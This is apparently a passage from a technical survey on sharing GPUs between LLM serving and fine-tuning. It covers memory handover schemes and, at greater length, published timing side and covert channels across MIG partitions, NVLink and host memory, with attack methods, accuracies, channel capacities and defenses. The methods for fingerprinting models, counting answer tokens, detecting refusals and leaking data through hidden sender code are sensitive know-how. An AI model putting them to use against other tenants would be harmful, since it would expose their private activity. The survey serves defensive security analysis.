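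The borrowed space is usually too small for a whole second model, so Harli keeps only a window of consecutive layers on the GPU. When the fine-tuning job finishes one layer, Harli moves that layer's frozen weights to host memory and loads the next layer outside the window. Activations and adapter weights stay on the GPU. If serving needs memory, Harli shrinks the window.

Moving a layer out takes time, so Harli always keeps some free space for serving:

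reserve = (T / 50) × N × m

T is the time in milliseconds to move one layer out, N is the largest number of requests in a batch, and m is the KV cache per token. The formula assumes that each request adds one token every 50 milliseconds. If T is 25 milliseconds and N is 256, Llama-3-8B needs a reserve of about 17 MB. This reserve covers the growth of requests already running. A new request with a 1,000-token prompt adds about 131 MB to the KV cache at once, so it may still have to wait for Harli to shrink the window.

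On the Ada 6000, Harli fine-tuned 75% faster on average than a fixed 60:40 division of SMs and memory, and decode met its target throughout. The gain comes from both flexible memory and flexible SM scheduling, which the researchers didn't measure separately. They found that memory still limited fine-tuning. When they split the serving model across GPUs, which left more memory free on each, average throughput rose by another 10%.

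### Why LoRA suits handover, and what it costs

Serving can reclaim memory from a fine-tuning job only if the job can recompute or reload the contents. With LoRA, only the shared weights and the small adapter state have to stay on the GPU. Full fine-tuning has to keep far more there, and *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) estimates that full fine-tuning often takes six to eight times as much memory as inference.

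For the 24-billion-parameter model, gradients at two bytes each would take about 43.9 GiB, as much as the weights. Together they would exceed the memory of an H100, even without optimizer state or KV cache. The job would also need its own copy of the weights, because full fine-tuning changes them. SIRIUS can train all of a model's parameters, but only if they and the optimizer state are small enough to stay on the GPU permanently.

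Fine-tuning has to repeat some work under both MOLT, which recomputes individual activations, and SIRIUS, which repeats whole batches. DeltaServe, built by Chen and colleagues, recomputes more from the start so that it uses very little memory. It saves only each layer's input, so even an 8,000-token example would need just 2 GB of saved data with an 8-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues didn't compare MOLT with DeltaServe, so it is unclear how much an operator gains from recomputing only when serving needs the memory, as MOLT does.

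Handover also ties two complex programs together. MOLT changes 23 files of vLLM and adds about 23,000 lines of code, including an extension for a particular build of PyTorch. An operator would have to check this code against every update of either program. A mistake about which memory is still in use could crash the job or corrupt its results.

Valve, by Liu and colleagues, runs offline inference beside serving on more than 8,000 production GPUs. It required far fewer changes to the serving software, under 20 lines. When serving needs memory, Valve pauses the offline job and then redirects the job's addresses to a spare page, so that the job reads meaningless data instead of crashing when it resumes. The serving software discards the affected results and recomputes them. The first token arrives less than 5% later than without the offline job.

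A fine-tuning job could not simply continue after such a redirection, because the meaningless data would distort its gradients. It would have to discard the step, as SIRIUS does, or track every missing activation, as MOLT does.

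## Timing leaks on a shared GPU, with and without partitions

A good scheduler can keep the slowdown of serving too small for users to notice, but even a tiny delay can reveal information about another tenant's activity. Suppose a program repeatedly times a task that takes 1,000 microseconds when the rest of the GPU is idle and 1,007 when another tenant's program is launching kernels. Times vary anyway, so one measurement reveals little, but thousands form a trace that shows when the other program was busy, for how long and in what rhythm.

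To interpret a trace, an attacker usually first trains a classifier, a small model that sorts traces by their likely source. They run the programs that the victim might be using, for example 20 well-known models, and train the classifier on traces of each. Then they record the victim and take the classifier's best match. Researchers usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it picks a given model with the share of that model's traces it identifies. Random guessing among 20 models would score about 5%. These tests assume that the victim's model is one of the 20, and the classifier will still pick one of them if it isn't.

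### How much information a channel can carry

Covert channels are easier to measure than side channels, because the researchers control the sender and know which bits it sent. The capacity C of a channel is the number of bits per second that the receiver can recover reliably:

C = R × (1 − H(e))

R is the raw rate, or the number of bits sent per second, and e is the error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each bit:

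H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals the raw rate. If half the bits are wrong, the received bits carry no information, so H is 1 and the capacity is zero.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, sent 8,500 bits per second between two MIG partitions with an error rate of 1.5%. This gives

H(0.015) = 0.015 × 6.06 + 0.985 × 0.022 ≈ 0.112

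C = 8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bits per second

An error rate of 1.5% therefore reduces the capacity by 11%, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and the sender has to include extra bits to correct them. The formula assumes that every error flips a bit, but the researchers also counted missing and surplus bits as errors, so the result is approximate.

At 7,500 bits per second, a prompt of 4,000 characters takes about four seconds to send. A rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at two bytes per value, takes nearly five minutes. The 140 GB of weights in Llama-3-70B would take more than four years. A channel this slow therefore threatens text, passwords and small adapters, but not whole models.

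A covert channel also needs code inside the victim's job that deliberately sends data. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework. A fine-tuning job that runs third-party training code on private data could contain such a sender, even if the operator has blocked the job's network access. A side channel has no deliberate sender, so researchers report the accuracy of the attacker's guesses rather than a channel capacity.

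### Timing the neighbor's turns

Without partitions, two programs normally share a GPU by taking turns (time slicing). TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack by Kim and colleagues, measures how long the victim's turns last. On three consumer GPUs, a turn lasted at most about 2 milliseconds and ended sooner if the program had less work. The attacker runs an empty loop that takes slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU interrupts it, gives the victim a turn and then finishes the loop. The attacker then subtracts the time the loop takes alone from the measured time, which leaves the length of the victim's turn plus about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead.

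Repeating this gives a sequence of turn lengths. A model with more or wider layers launches a different series of kernels, so it produces a different sequence.

Most timing attacks require the attacker and the victim to compete for a particular component, such as a cache. The empty loop only needs a turn on the GPU, as every program does, and it reads no data and does no useful calculation. Dividing the caches between tenants therefore wouldn't stop the attack, and neither would hiding the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as cache misses.

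In the main test, the victim trained one of 20 image-recognition models, and the attacker identified which one with an average F1 score of 94.40%. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on images that the attacker hadn't used in preparation. The trace therefore depends much more on the model's structure than on the training data, so the attacker can learn little about the data from it.

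Other programs on the GPU make the attack less accurate. Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three background programs on an RTX 4090. When the same number ran during preparation and the attack, the average F1 score was 86%. When the numbers differed, the average was 68%. The worst score, with one program during preparation and three during the attack, was 50%, still ten times better than guessing. The researchers suggest that an attacker could count active processes with NVIDIA's monitoring tool and adapt, but this depends on whether the operator lets tenants see them. The load on a serving node changes from second to second, so the lower scores are probably more realistic.

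Earlier attacks also exploited a GPU's switches between programs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack, recovered a model's layers and their sizes from delays during these switches. According to Kim and colleagues, Leaky DNN relied on performance counters. NVIDIA had already restricted the counters to privileged users after an earlier attack, so the attackers got around the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH needs neither the counters nor an old driver.

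An operator could make the attack harder by reducing the precision of the timing functions programs can call, or by changing the maximum length of a turn. Kim and colleagues also propose giving every program turns of equal length by assigning each container the same number of time-slicing replicas in Kubernetes. This probably wouldn't work as they describe, because the number of replicas doesn't determine a container's share of GPU time.

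### Leaks under MPS and between virtual machines

Two MPS clients run at the same time instead of taking turns, and Kim and colleagues confirmed that this removes the signal between them. MPS didn't protect a web browser, because graphics programs can't be MPS clients and the GPU still alternates between graphics programs and MPS clients. With MPS on, the attacker could identify with 93.56% accuracy which of 200 websites the browser was showing. Fine-tuning and serving could both be MPS clients, so this exception wouldn't affect them.

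MPS clients also share the GPU's caches, which allows an attack called Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of a cache with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the neighbor has used that part of the cache and displaced the data. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have shown that such attacks work on GPUs without MIG.

Zhang and colleagues object that attacks under MPS are unrealistic because clouds shouldn't use MPS for tenants who don't trust each other. One reason they give is that MPS clients lack separate address spaces. This conflicts with NVIDIA's current documentation, but NVIDIA gives much the same advice about when to use MPS.

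Virtual GPUs are a more realistic target, because clouds such as Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud rent them to customers who don't know each other. With time slicing, the virtual machines never run on the GPU at the same moment, so the attacker has to look for traces left by the victim's turn. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, found such traces in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's virtual addresses to physical memory because looking them up again is slow. The attacker fills the TLB with translations for their own memory before the victim's turn and times reads of that memory afterwards. Slow reads show which of those translations the victim displaced.

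The ordinary data caches would be less useful, because the victim can overwrite most of their contents during a turn of several milliseconds. Each TLB entry covers much more memory than a cache line, so the pattern in the TLB survives longer. The researchers also found that a program on a virtual GPU uses the same virtual addresses on every run, even with address randomization on, which makes its pattern easier to recognize.

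Jin and colleagues tested the attack on the A10, a GPU commonly rented out in parts. It identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which web pages a virtual desktop user opened, and it revealed hidden opponents in a video game. Neither test involved a language model. NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug, but told them that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

### The argument that partitions stop leaks

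MIG gives each tenant a separate slice of the hardware. The argument for it as a defense is that a timing leak requires something both jobs share, and MIG partitions share nothing, so no timing leak can pass between them.

A timing leak needs a resource that the attacker and victim share. If they are in different partitions, MIG stops TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, because programs in separate partitions don't take turns with each other. It also stops Prime+Probe attacks on the L2 cache. Gu and colleagues found that on an H100, one partition's reads and writes could not displace another's data from that cache. MIG does not stop either attack between tenants in the same partition, such as those whose virtual GPUs take turns within it.

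Partitions still share some hardware. For example, NVIDIA does not guarantee that the PCIe bus is separated between them. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao et al., 2024) demonstrates covert and side channels between partitions that use PCIe and other parts of the GPU outside the compute units, without administrator privileges. One of its methods, shown on GPU memory, relies on frequency scaling, in which hardware changes its clock speed.

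PCIe attacks depend on the victim moving a lot of data. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier studies assumed either that the victim was training or that its model was too large for the GPU and had to be swapped in and out. A serving job whose model fits in GPU memory produces little PCIe traffic. Fine-tuning is a better target, especially if the job keeps the frozen weights in host memory and loads them layer by layer.

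Researchers have also found exceptions to NVIDIA's claim that each partition has a separate and isolated path through the GPU's memory system.

### An undivided translation cache

Zhang and colleagues studied the three-level TLB on NVIDIA's A30 and A100, the first generation of GPUs with MIG. The last level had the same size and structure when measured from inside a partition as it did on the undivided GPU, and further tests confirmed that all partitions share it.

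A memory read took less than 850 clock cycles if the TLB held the address translation, and almost always more than 1,250 if it didn't. The sender in the covert channel displaces translations in one half of the last-level TLB to transmit a 0, and in the other half to transmit a 1. The receiver times reads that depend on each half to find out which half's reads have become slow.

The channel reached 31 kilobits per second in the laboratory, with an error rate of 0.21%. The researchers then rented three partitions of one A100 from Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider, under separate accounts. Training in a partition not involved in the exchange had no noticeable effect on the channel. When the sender's partition was also training an image model, the rate fell to 25 kilobits per second and the error rate rose to 0.47%. An active training job can therefore hide a sender without slowing it much.

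Ordinary programs rarely use the last level, because the levels above it, which MIG does separate, can cover up to 64 GB of memory. This keeps the channel clear, but it also means that a victim that isn't sending on purpose leaves few traces. In a preliminary side-channel test, Zhang and colleagues identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks was running, but Gu and colleagues note that the attack only works while a model is loading. They also cite NVIDIA's statement that it has closed this leak on Hopper, the generation of the H100.

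### Memory barriers on Hopper

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the newer version of MIG on Hopper. In one partition, they ran a program that hardly used memory and measured its L2 activity with NVIDIA's performance profiler. When a program in another partition launched kernels, the profiler recorded tens of thousands of extra requests.

The requests were memory barriers, which make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The researchers concluded that the driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and that each barrier affects the L2 cache of every partition. Repeated kernel launches in one partition made certain reads in another take only 0.7% longer on average. The times of ordinary reads varied too much to show this slowdown reliably, but a special type of read took clearly different times with and without the barriers.

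The attacker and the victim are ordinary users with separate partitions. They don't need to share any data or CPU hardware. The attacker can run programs only in their own partition. The victim runs a language model that processes one request at a time.

A language model launches kernels constantly. One answer from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, involved about 19,000 launches. Prefill runs long kernels with few launches, while decode runs short kernels in quick succession, so the attacker can tell the two phases apart. This led to four main results on the H100:

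- The attacker identified which of 20 models the victim was running with an F1 score of 94.28%, although the prompts varied. The models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters.
- For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attacker determined the exact number of output tokens with 97.4% accuracy, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. Each token adds another decode step, so longer answers take measurably longer.
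- The length of the prompt was harder to find, because prefill processes all its tokens together. The attacker could distinguish lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. With Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was too short for a useful estimate.
- With a mixture-of-experts model, the attacker told 20 prompts of equal length apart with an F1 score of 99%. Different prompts use different experts, which changes the timing of the kernels.

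The result for prompts of equal length shows that a trace can depend on a prompt's content as well as its length. But the attacker had recorded the same 20 prompts beforehand, so the test shows that an attacker can recognize a known prompt, but not that they can read an unknown one.

The attack also worked on the H200. On the older A30 and A100, launching a kernel doesn't issue these barriers, so the side channel fails. Some other actions still issue them, including copying data to or from the GPU. A fine-tuning job that keeps swapping weights might therefore be detectable on an A100 too, though the researchers did not test this.

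They suggest two defenses. The first is to issue random barriers that hide the real ones. A tenant could do this from a second partition, but would have to pay for that partition. Adding the barriers to the serving program itself would be cheaper, but would slow its memory operations considerably. The second defense is to merge many short kernels into fewer long ones, which takes a lot of work and is especially difficult if the program relies on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. Serving software that uses CUDA graphs already starts many kernels with one command, which might also weaken the signal, but someone would have to measure the effect.

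NVIDIA gave Gu and colleagues no details of a fix for Hopper. It told them that MIG on the newer Blackwell GPUs has stronger isolation, which makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. If so, the leak is weaker on Blackwell but may still exist.

### Page migration on Grace Hopper

The attacks in *PAGE404* target the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and a 72-core CPU in one module. A fast link lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. When the GPU has read the same region a set number of times (256 by default), it sends the driver a request to move the page in use to GPU memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found leaks in both the counters that track these reads and the driver's handling of the requests.

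The GPU has only 256 such counters, and all MIG partitions share them. The sender transmits a 1 by reading many regions, which displaces the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page does not move. If the page moves as expected, the receiver records a 0. This is the channel that reached 8,500 bits per second. A version that used twice as many counters reached 15,500, with about 5% errors.

The driver leaks timing information because it handles requests from all the partitions. An attacker's request may have to wait while the driver handles a neighbor's memory allocations or page faults (requests for data that isn't in GPU memory), and the attacker detects this by measuring how long their own page takes to move. As a covert channel, this reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of the runs succeeded, because the attacker can't control how busy the driver is.

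The table compares the channels that cross MIG partitions. Apart from the peak that Gu and colleagues report, the capacities follow from the formula.

| Source | Shared component | GPU | Raw rate (bit/s) | Error rate | Capacity (bit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-level TLB | A30 | 31,470 | 0.21% | 30,800 |
| Zhang and colleagues, sender also training | Last-level TLB | A100 | 25,420 | 0.47% | 24,300 |
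| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page-migration counters | GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, more counters | Page-migration counters | GH200 | 15,500 | about 5% | 11,100 |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver | GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100, when it works |
| Gu and colleagues | Memory barriers | H100 | Varied | Varied | 1,570 at most |

An attacker can use a channel to spy on an uncooperative victim only if the victim's ordinary work affects that channel, however high its capacity. Most programs hardly affect the TLB channel, although it is the fastest in the table. The barrier channel is the slowest, but it revealed the exact length of answers because every language model launches kernels.

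In the side-channel tests on the GH200, the attacker and the victim had separate GPU partitions and ran in separate containers on one machine, so they shared its GPU driver. The researchers regard this as the strongest separation available there, because NVIDIA's virtual GPU software doesn't support Arm processors such as the GH200's. The attacker had only ordinary user privileges.

The attacker timed page moves to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, which had different driver and software versions. An attacker who can't rent the same kind of machine for training should therefore expect to do worse. From the same timings, the attacker could also identify which of 25 CPU test programs was running, with an F1 score of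 about 89%, even though the programs didn't use the GPU.

The researchers also estimated the number of tokens in a request to Gemma 3 1B, counting prompt and answer together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They call this estimating the prompt length, but the prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the answers 9 to 128, so most of the variation came from the answers. They used the same 20 prompts for preparation and testing, which makes the task easier than it would be with unknown requests.

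The victim was also very slow, taking about 39 seconds to generate an answer of 128 tokens, or roughly 0.3 seconds per token. At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.4 seconds. The same timing error against a service that takes 40 milliseconds per token would be about 35 tokens.

A more basic limit is that the estimate relies on signals from the victim's program starting and shutting down. In the test, the program shut down once the answer was complete. A real serving program loads its model once and then runs for hours or days, so individual requests would have no such markers. The comparison between providers also relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which an attacker who arrives later would miss.

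### Batching, noise and NVIDIA's reply

Both teams assumed a batch size of one when estimating answer lengths, but busy services decode many requests together. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that with larger batches, an attacker might see when some answers end but couldn't match each length to a prompt. They argue that customers mostly rent MIG partitions for light use, where one request at a time is common. That is plausible for a private assistant, but less so for an operator who fills idle time on a busy serving node. Batching doesn't hide which model is running or when it is active.

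Other tenants add noise, because the attacker can't tell whose barriers they are seeing. One additional program that launched 1,000 kernels per second cut the capacity of the barrier channel from 1,570 to 1,300 bits per second. Two programs that each launched 3,000 per second cut it to 770. These launch rates are low for language models. GPT-Neo 1.3B made its 19,000 launches in at most three seconds, or more than 6,000 per second. The test measured a covert channel, whose sender can repeat or slow down its message. The victim of a side-channel attack doesn't help the attacker this way, so noise would probably reduce accuracy more.

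NVIDIA acknowledged the *PAGE404* findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. They add that tenants on systems with several GH200 modules can still delay each other through the driver and memory operations.

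This reply answers the point about NVLink but not the one about how coarse the leak is. NVIDIA is right that the attacks recovered no text, and the limits of the length test support its view. Still, even a coarse leak can expose which model a company uses or how busy it is, which the company may want to hide. The flaw in the argument for partitions also remains, because nothing in the reply contradicts the claim that the partitions share the counters.

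Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose closing the leaks by dividing the counters among partitions and isolating each tenant's work in the driver. Virtual GPUs give each tenant a separate driver, but a common manager on the host still coordinates them, so delays might show up there instead. The researchers cite MIGraine, another 2026 attack, which used page faults to leak information between MIG partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU.

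### What each tenant could learn

Suppose a fine-tuning customer has one partition of an H100 and a company serves a language model in another. The measurements show that the customer could identify a small model from a known list and, if the model answers one request at a time, count the tokens in its answers. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that prompt and answer lengths can hint at the task. For instance, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary.

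The customer could probably also learn when the service is busy, because the service launches kernels only when it has requests to answer. This is an inference from the covert channel, where the receiver only distinguishes activity from inactivity. Over several weeks, the customer could learn a competitor's busiest hours and whether its business is growing.

If the operator runs fine-tuning only in the gaps between inference requests, the customer may not need an attack to estimate inference traffic. Their job slows down when traffic rises, so its speed in tokens per second roughly indicates the load. None of these timing studies tested this.

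There is less direct evidence that a serving tenant could spy on a fine-tuning job. Kim and colleagues identified models during training, but these were image models on consumer GPUs without partitions. A LoRA job repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so an attacker could plausibly identify the base model, count the steps and notice when the job ends. If the job trains on examples of different lengths without padding them to a common size, the duration of each step might also reveal roughly how long its examples are.

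These attacks did not recover training examples or adapter weights from a job that wasn't cooperating with the attacker. To get that data, the attacker would need either malicious code inside the job to send it out over a covert channel, or a way to read the memory directly.

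## Timing leaks between separate GPUs in one server

Most of the leaks in the previous section come from hardware inside one GPU, such as its L2 cache or its translation cache. An operator can avoid these leaks by giving each tenant a separate GPU. But NVLink may still connect those GPUs, and they still reach host memory through the server's CPUs. Researchers have found timing leaks on both paths.

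### Caches and links between GPUs

On a server with NVLink, a program on one GPU can allocate and read memory on another. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) found in *Spy in the GPU-box* that data read this way goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory, not the GPU that reads it. An attacker on GPU 1 can therefore carry out a Prime+Probe attack on GPU 0's L2 cache over NVLink without running a kernel on GPU 0.

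The researchers built the attack on a DGX-1, an older server with eight P100 GPUs, with no other jobs running. As a covert channel, it carried 3.95 megabytes per second, far more than any of the channels between MIG partitions, with an error rate of 1.3%. As a side channel, it identified with 99.91% accuracy which of six standard programs was running. In another test, the victim trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512, so the attacker could infer the network's size.

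MIG would not stop the attack, because it doesn't separate memory requests that arrive from another GPU over NVLink. The attack requires access to memory on the victim's GPU. Operators can now block that access by placing tenants in separate NVLink partitions, which NVIDIA defines as groups of GPUs that may communicate directly with one another. NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management* says that each link belongs to one tenant, but warns that changing the partitions disrupts running jobs, so an operator can't easily redraw them whenever fine-tuning takes over or returns a GPU.

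NVBleed, a 2025 attack, exploits traffic on the links between GPUs in two ways. Programs that send data over the same link delay each other, so an attacker can detect another program's traffic by timing their own transfers. The links also have performance counters that record traffic, and an attacker who can read them doesn't need to time anything. The tests used a DGX-1 and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. A covert channel based on delays reached 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%, a capacity of about 51 kilobits per second after accounting for errors. With the counters, an attacker could recognize which application was using the links. On Google Cloud, information also leaked from one virtual machine to another.

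NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters, which NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* dates to driver version 418.43 on Linux, does nothing about the delays.

*CloakLM* (2026), which describes a defense against model weight theft, argues that timing attacks over shared connections reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. A timing attack in a November 2026 study recovered more than that, and it worked between GPUs without NVLink.

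### Two GPUs, one memory controller

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, describe a leak that arises when one GPU writes to host memory. Suppose the victim uses GPU 0 and the attacker uses GPU 1:

1. GPU 0 writes data to host memory, for example because the victim's model doesn't fit on the GPU.
2. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses of these writes into physical locations. It also keeps each device within the memory it may use.
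3. If a translation is missing from the IOMMU's own translation cache, the IOMMU looks it up in page tables, which are themselves in host memory.
4. The victim's data and these lookups pass through a memory controller, the circuit that handles access to a CPU's memory. If the attacker's reads use the same controller, they take longer.

The attacker repeatedly reads their own buffer in host memory and records how long each read takes. This requires no administrator rights or performance counters, and the attacker never accesses the victim's data.

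The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the victim writes to, which the researchers call its footprint. When the victim wrote 4 GB/s to the same small region over and over, the attacker's reads did not slow down. When it spread the same 4 GB/s over a large region, they took 80 nanoseconds longer. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB and then leveled off. Song and colleagues summarize this as

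delay ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint)

where k is a constant and f rises from almost zero for a tiny region to a maximum for a large one. Bandwidth therefore matters only if the footprint is large enough. Each additional GB/s added about 1 nanosecond with a region of 8 MiB and 3.8 nanoseconds with one of 128 MiB.

### The evidence for address lookups

A large footprint should overflow the IOMMU's translation cache and cause more lookups, which would explain the pattern. The researchers tested this by changing one condition at a time. The table's first four rows come from a workstation with one CPU, and the last two come from a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory controller.

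| Victim's activity | Increase in the attacker's read time |
|---|---|
| Writes over a large region, IOMMU on | 70 to 79 ns |
| The same, IOMMU off | None (−0.5 ns) |
| The same, IOMMU on again | 70 ns |
| Reads from host memory instead of writes | Under 1 ns |
| Writes through the attacker's memory controller | 336 ns |
| Writes through the other memory controller | 0.3 ns |

The delay disappeared with the IOMMU off and returned with it on, so address translation must play a part. The workstation's two GPUs had separate IOMMUs and translation caches, so the jobs weren't competing for cache entries. The comparison between controllers shows where they did compete. A program on the CPU could also slow the attacker's reads, but only when its data exceeded the CPU's 82.5 MB cache and it had to use host memory. Heavy computation on the victim's GPU had almost no effect.

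This makes lookups the most likely cause, but Song and colleagues could not observe them directly, and turning off the IOMMU may also change other things about how data reaches memory. They could turn it off only on the workstation, because they did not administer the other two machines, so the cause on those two is less certain.

### Answer lengths, refusals and secret messages

The side-channel attacks targeted a language model with some of its weights in host memory. While the model generated an answer, its GPU kept writing activations, keys and values to the host. The attacker's reads slowed when generation started and sped up again when it ended, and the time in between indicated the answer's length.

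The attacker learned the relation between duration and answer length from one run of the serving program, then used it to estimate lengths in a new run. The estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths, so they put the answers in almost the right order. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.95 or higher. In these tests, the researchers set the length of each answer. When the model could end its answers itself, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

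These correlations include only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. With the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine new runs. In the other three, slow drift in the read times hid some answers, or the detector split single answers into many pieces. Requests also had to be at least a couple of seconds apart. When the victim generated two answers at a time, the detector found only two periods of activity across 60 requests.

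Duration can also reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues measured the attack's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.955, on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, using 44 prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and didn't work on Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts and took about as long to refuse as to answer.

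These attacks can detect refusals, which reveal something about the content of a private request, so *CloakLM*'s description of them as coarse is no longer quite accurate. But the victims were unusually easy to observe. One generated 3.06 tokens per second, or about 330 milliseconds per token, while a service with a 40-millisecond target would have to be about eight times as fast. The length and refusal attacks also worked only when host memory was busy. The attacker can use its own resources to create this load, but a neighbor's fine-tuning job might make that unnecessary.

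In the covert channel, a cooperating sender writes over a large region to transmit a 1 and pauses to transmit a 0. At 20 bits per second, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and repeat tests had error rates of 1 to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong, which leaves a capacity of about 56 bits per second. At that speed, the attacker gets only three measurements per bit because the sender's writes slow the attacker's reads.

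### Why a production serving stack did not leak

Song and colleagues also tried to spy on vLLM running with LMCache, a widely used type of set-up that copies KV caches to host memory. They measured how often a timing taken while the victim was active was longer than one taken while it was idle. A score of 0.5 means the signal is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. In four tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were between 0.495 and 0.497, even though writes peaked at 8.47 GB/s in one test.

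This is probably because the software writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and then pauses, so its average rate is low. In a separate test, artificial traffic caused no detectable delay below an average of about 2 GB/s. Above that, steadier traffic was easier to detect. At an average of 8 GB/s, the delay was 2.2 nanoseconds when the victim wrote a quarter of the time and 4.5 nanoseconds when it wrote continuously.

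The 2 GB/s threshold comes from a single series of measurements on one rented machine. On the workstation, the attacker could detect the activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote less than 1 GB/s. Operators therefore can't assume that 2 GB/s is a safe limit on other hardware.

### Would fine-tuning be exposed?

Nobody has measured this leak with a fine-tuning job as the victim. Song and colleagues suggest that saving large checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) would be exposed, but they did not test it. Other conclusions about fine-tuning jobs are inferred from how much data different jobs write.

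LoRA fine-tuning is probably a poor target. A job that keeps its frozen weights in host memory mostly reads them, and reads don't cause the delay. It writes only the small adapter's data, unless it also stores activations on the host.

Full fine-tuning is more exposed if the optimizer runs on the CPU, because the GPUs then write the gradients to host memory at every step. *ZenFlow* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured such a job with a 7-billion-parameter model on four A100s. The job transferred 14 GB of gradients in each step of about seven seconds, or 2 GB/s on average. The transfer overlaps with the two-second backward pass, during which the rate is about 7 GB/s. That rate is right at the threshold from the rented machine, and the footprint is far above 24 MiB. If the GPUs' writes went to two memory controllers, each would handle only part of the traffic.

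*FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a steadier pattern in reinforcement-learning training. Several times per training step, each GPU process copied about 63 GB of gradients to the host at 1.8 GB/s, which takes 35 seconds. Two such processes on one memory controller would together write 3.6 GB/s. To save time, the developers later kept most of these gradients on the GPU until the end of the step, which should also make the job harder to detect.

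Other software writes in short bursts. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) describes a system whose gradient transfers took 22 to 25 milliseconds and overlapped with backward computation that took 170 to 910 milliseconds. The GPU was therefore writing gradients for at most 13% of the backward computation, much like the serving software that did not leak. The system also moves activations to the host during the forward pass, which would add to the signal.

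An attacker who detected a fine-tuning job could probably learn when it runs and how long each step takes. They would learn little about the training data from the gradient transfers, because the gradients are the same size whatever the examples contain.

### Two tested defenses

The more effective defense is to place tenants who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers. In the test, this cut the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. On a server with two CPUs, like the one tested, it separates only two groups of tenants. Separating more groups would require more controllers, or each customer would have to rent a whole server. The operator must also keep each job's buffers in the right CPU's memory. Song and colleagues did not measure the overhead of these restrictions.

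The other defense is to write to extra pages so that the victim's footprint stays constant. In a test where the attacker had to tell a small footprint from a large one, padding to 64 MiB reduced balanced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.70. Padding to 256 MiB reduced it to 0.47, no better than guessing, even when the attacker retrained on the padded traffic. These extra writes use memory bandwidth, and their effect on serving speed is unknown. To hide the length of answers, the victim would presumably also have to keep writing between requests, since that attack relies on when writing starts and stops.

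Turning off the IOMMU also removed the signal, but it would remove the protection that confines each device to its own memory. The researchers plan to inform hardware and cloud vendors but had not reported doing so by publication, so there is no vendor response yet.

### What a slow channel can carry

The time to send data over a covert channel is the data's size in bits divided by the channel's rate. A 14-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 28 GB, or 224 billion bits. The table gives transfer times for this model, a 256-bit encryption key, a 4,000-character prompt, and a 34 MB adapter (rank 16, for 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096). The times ignore errors, so real transfers would take somewhat longer. For comparison, the table also includes PAGE404's page-migration channel between MIG partitions.

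| Channel | Bits per second | Key | Prompt | Adapter | 28 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 27 minutes | 155 days | 355 years |
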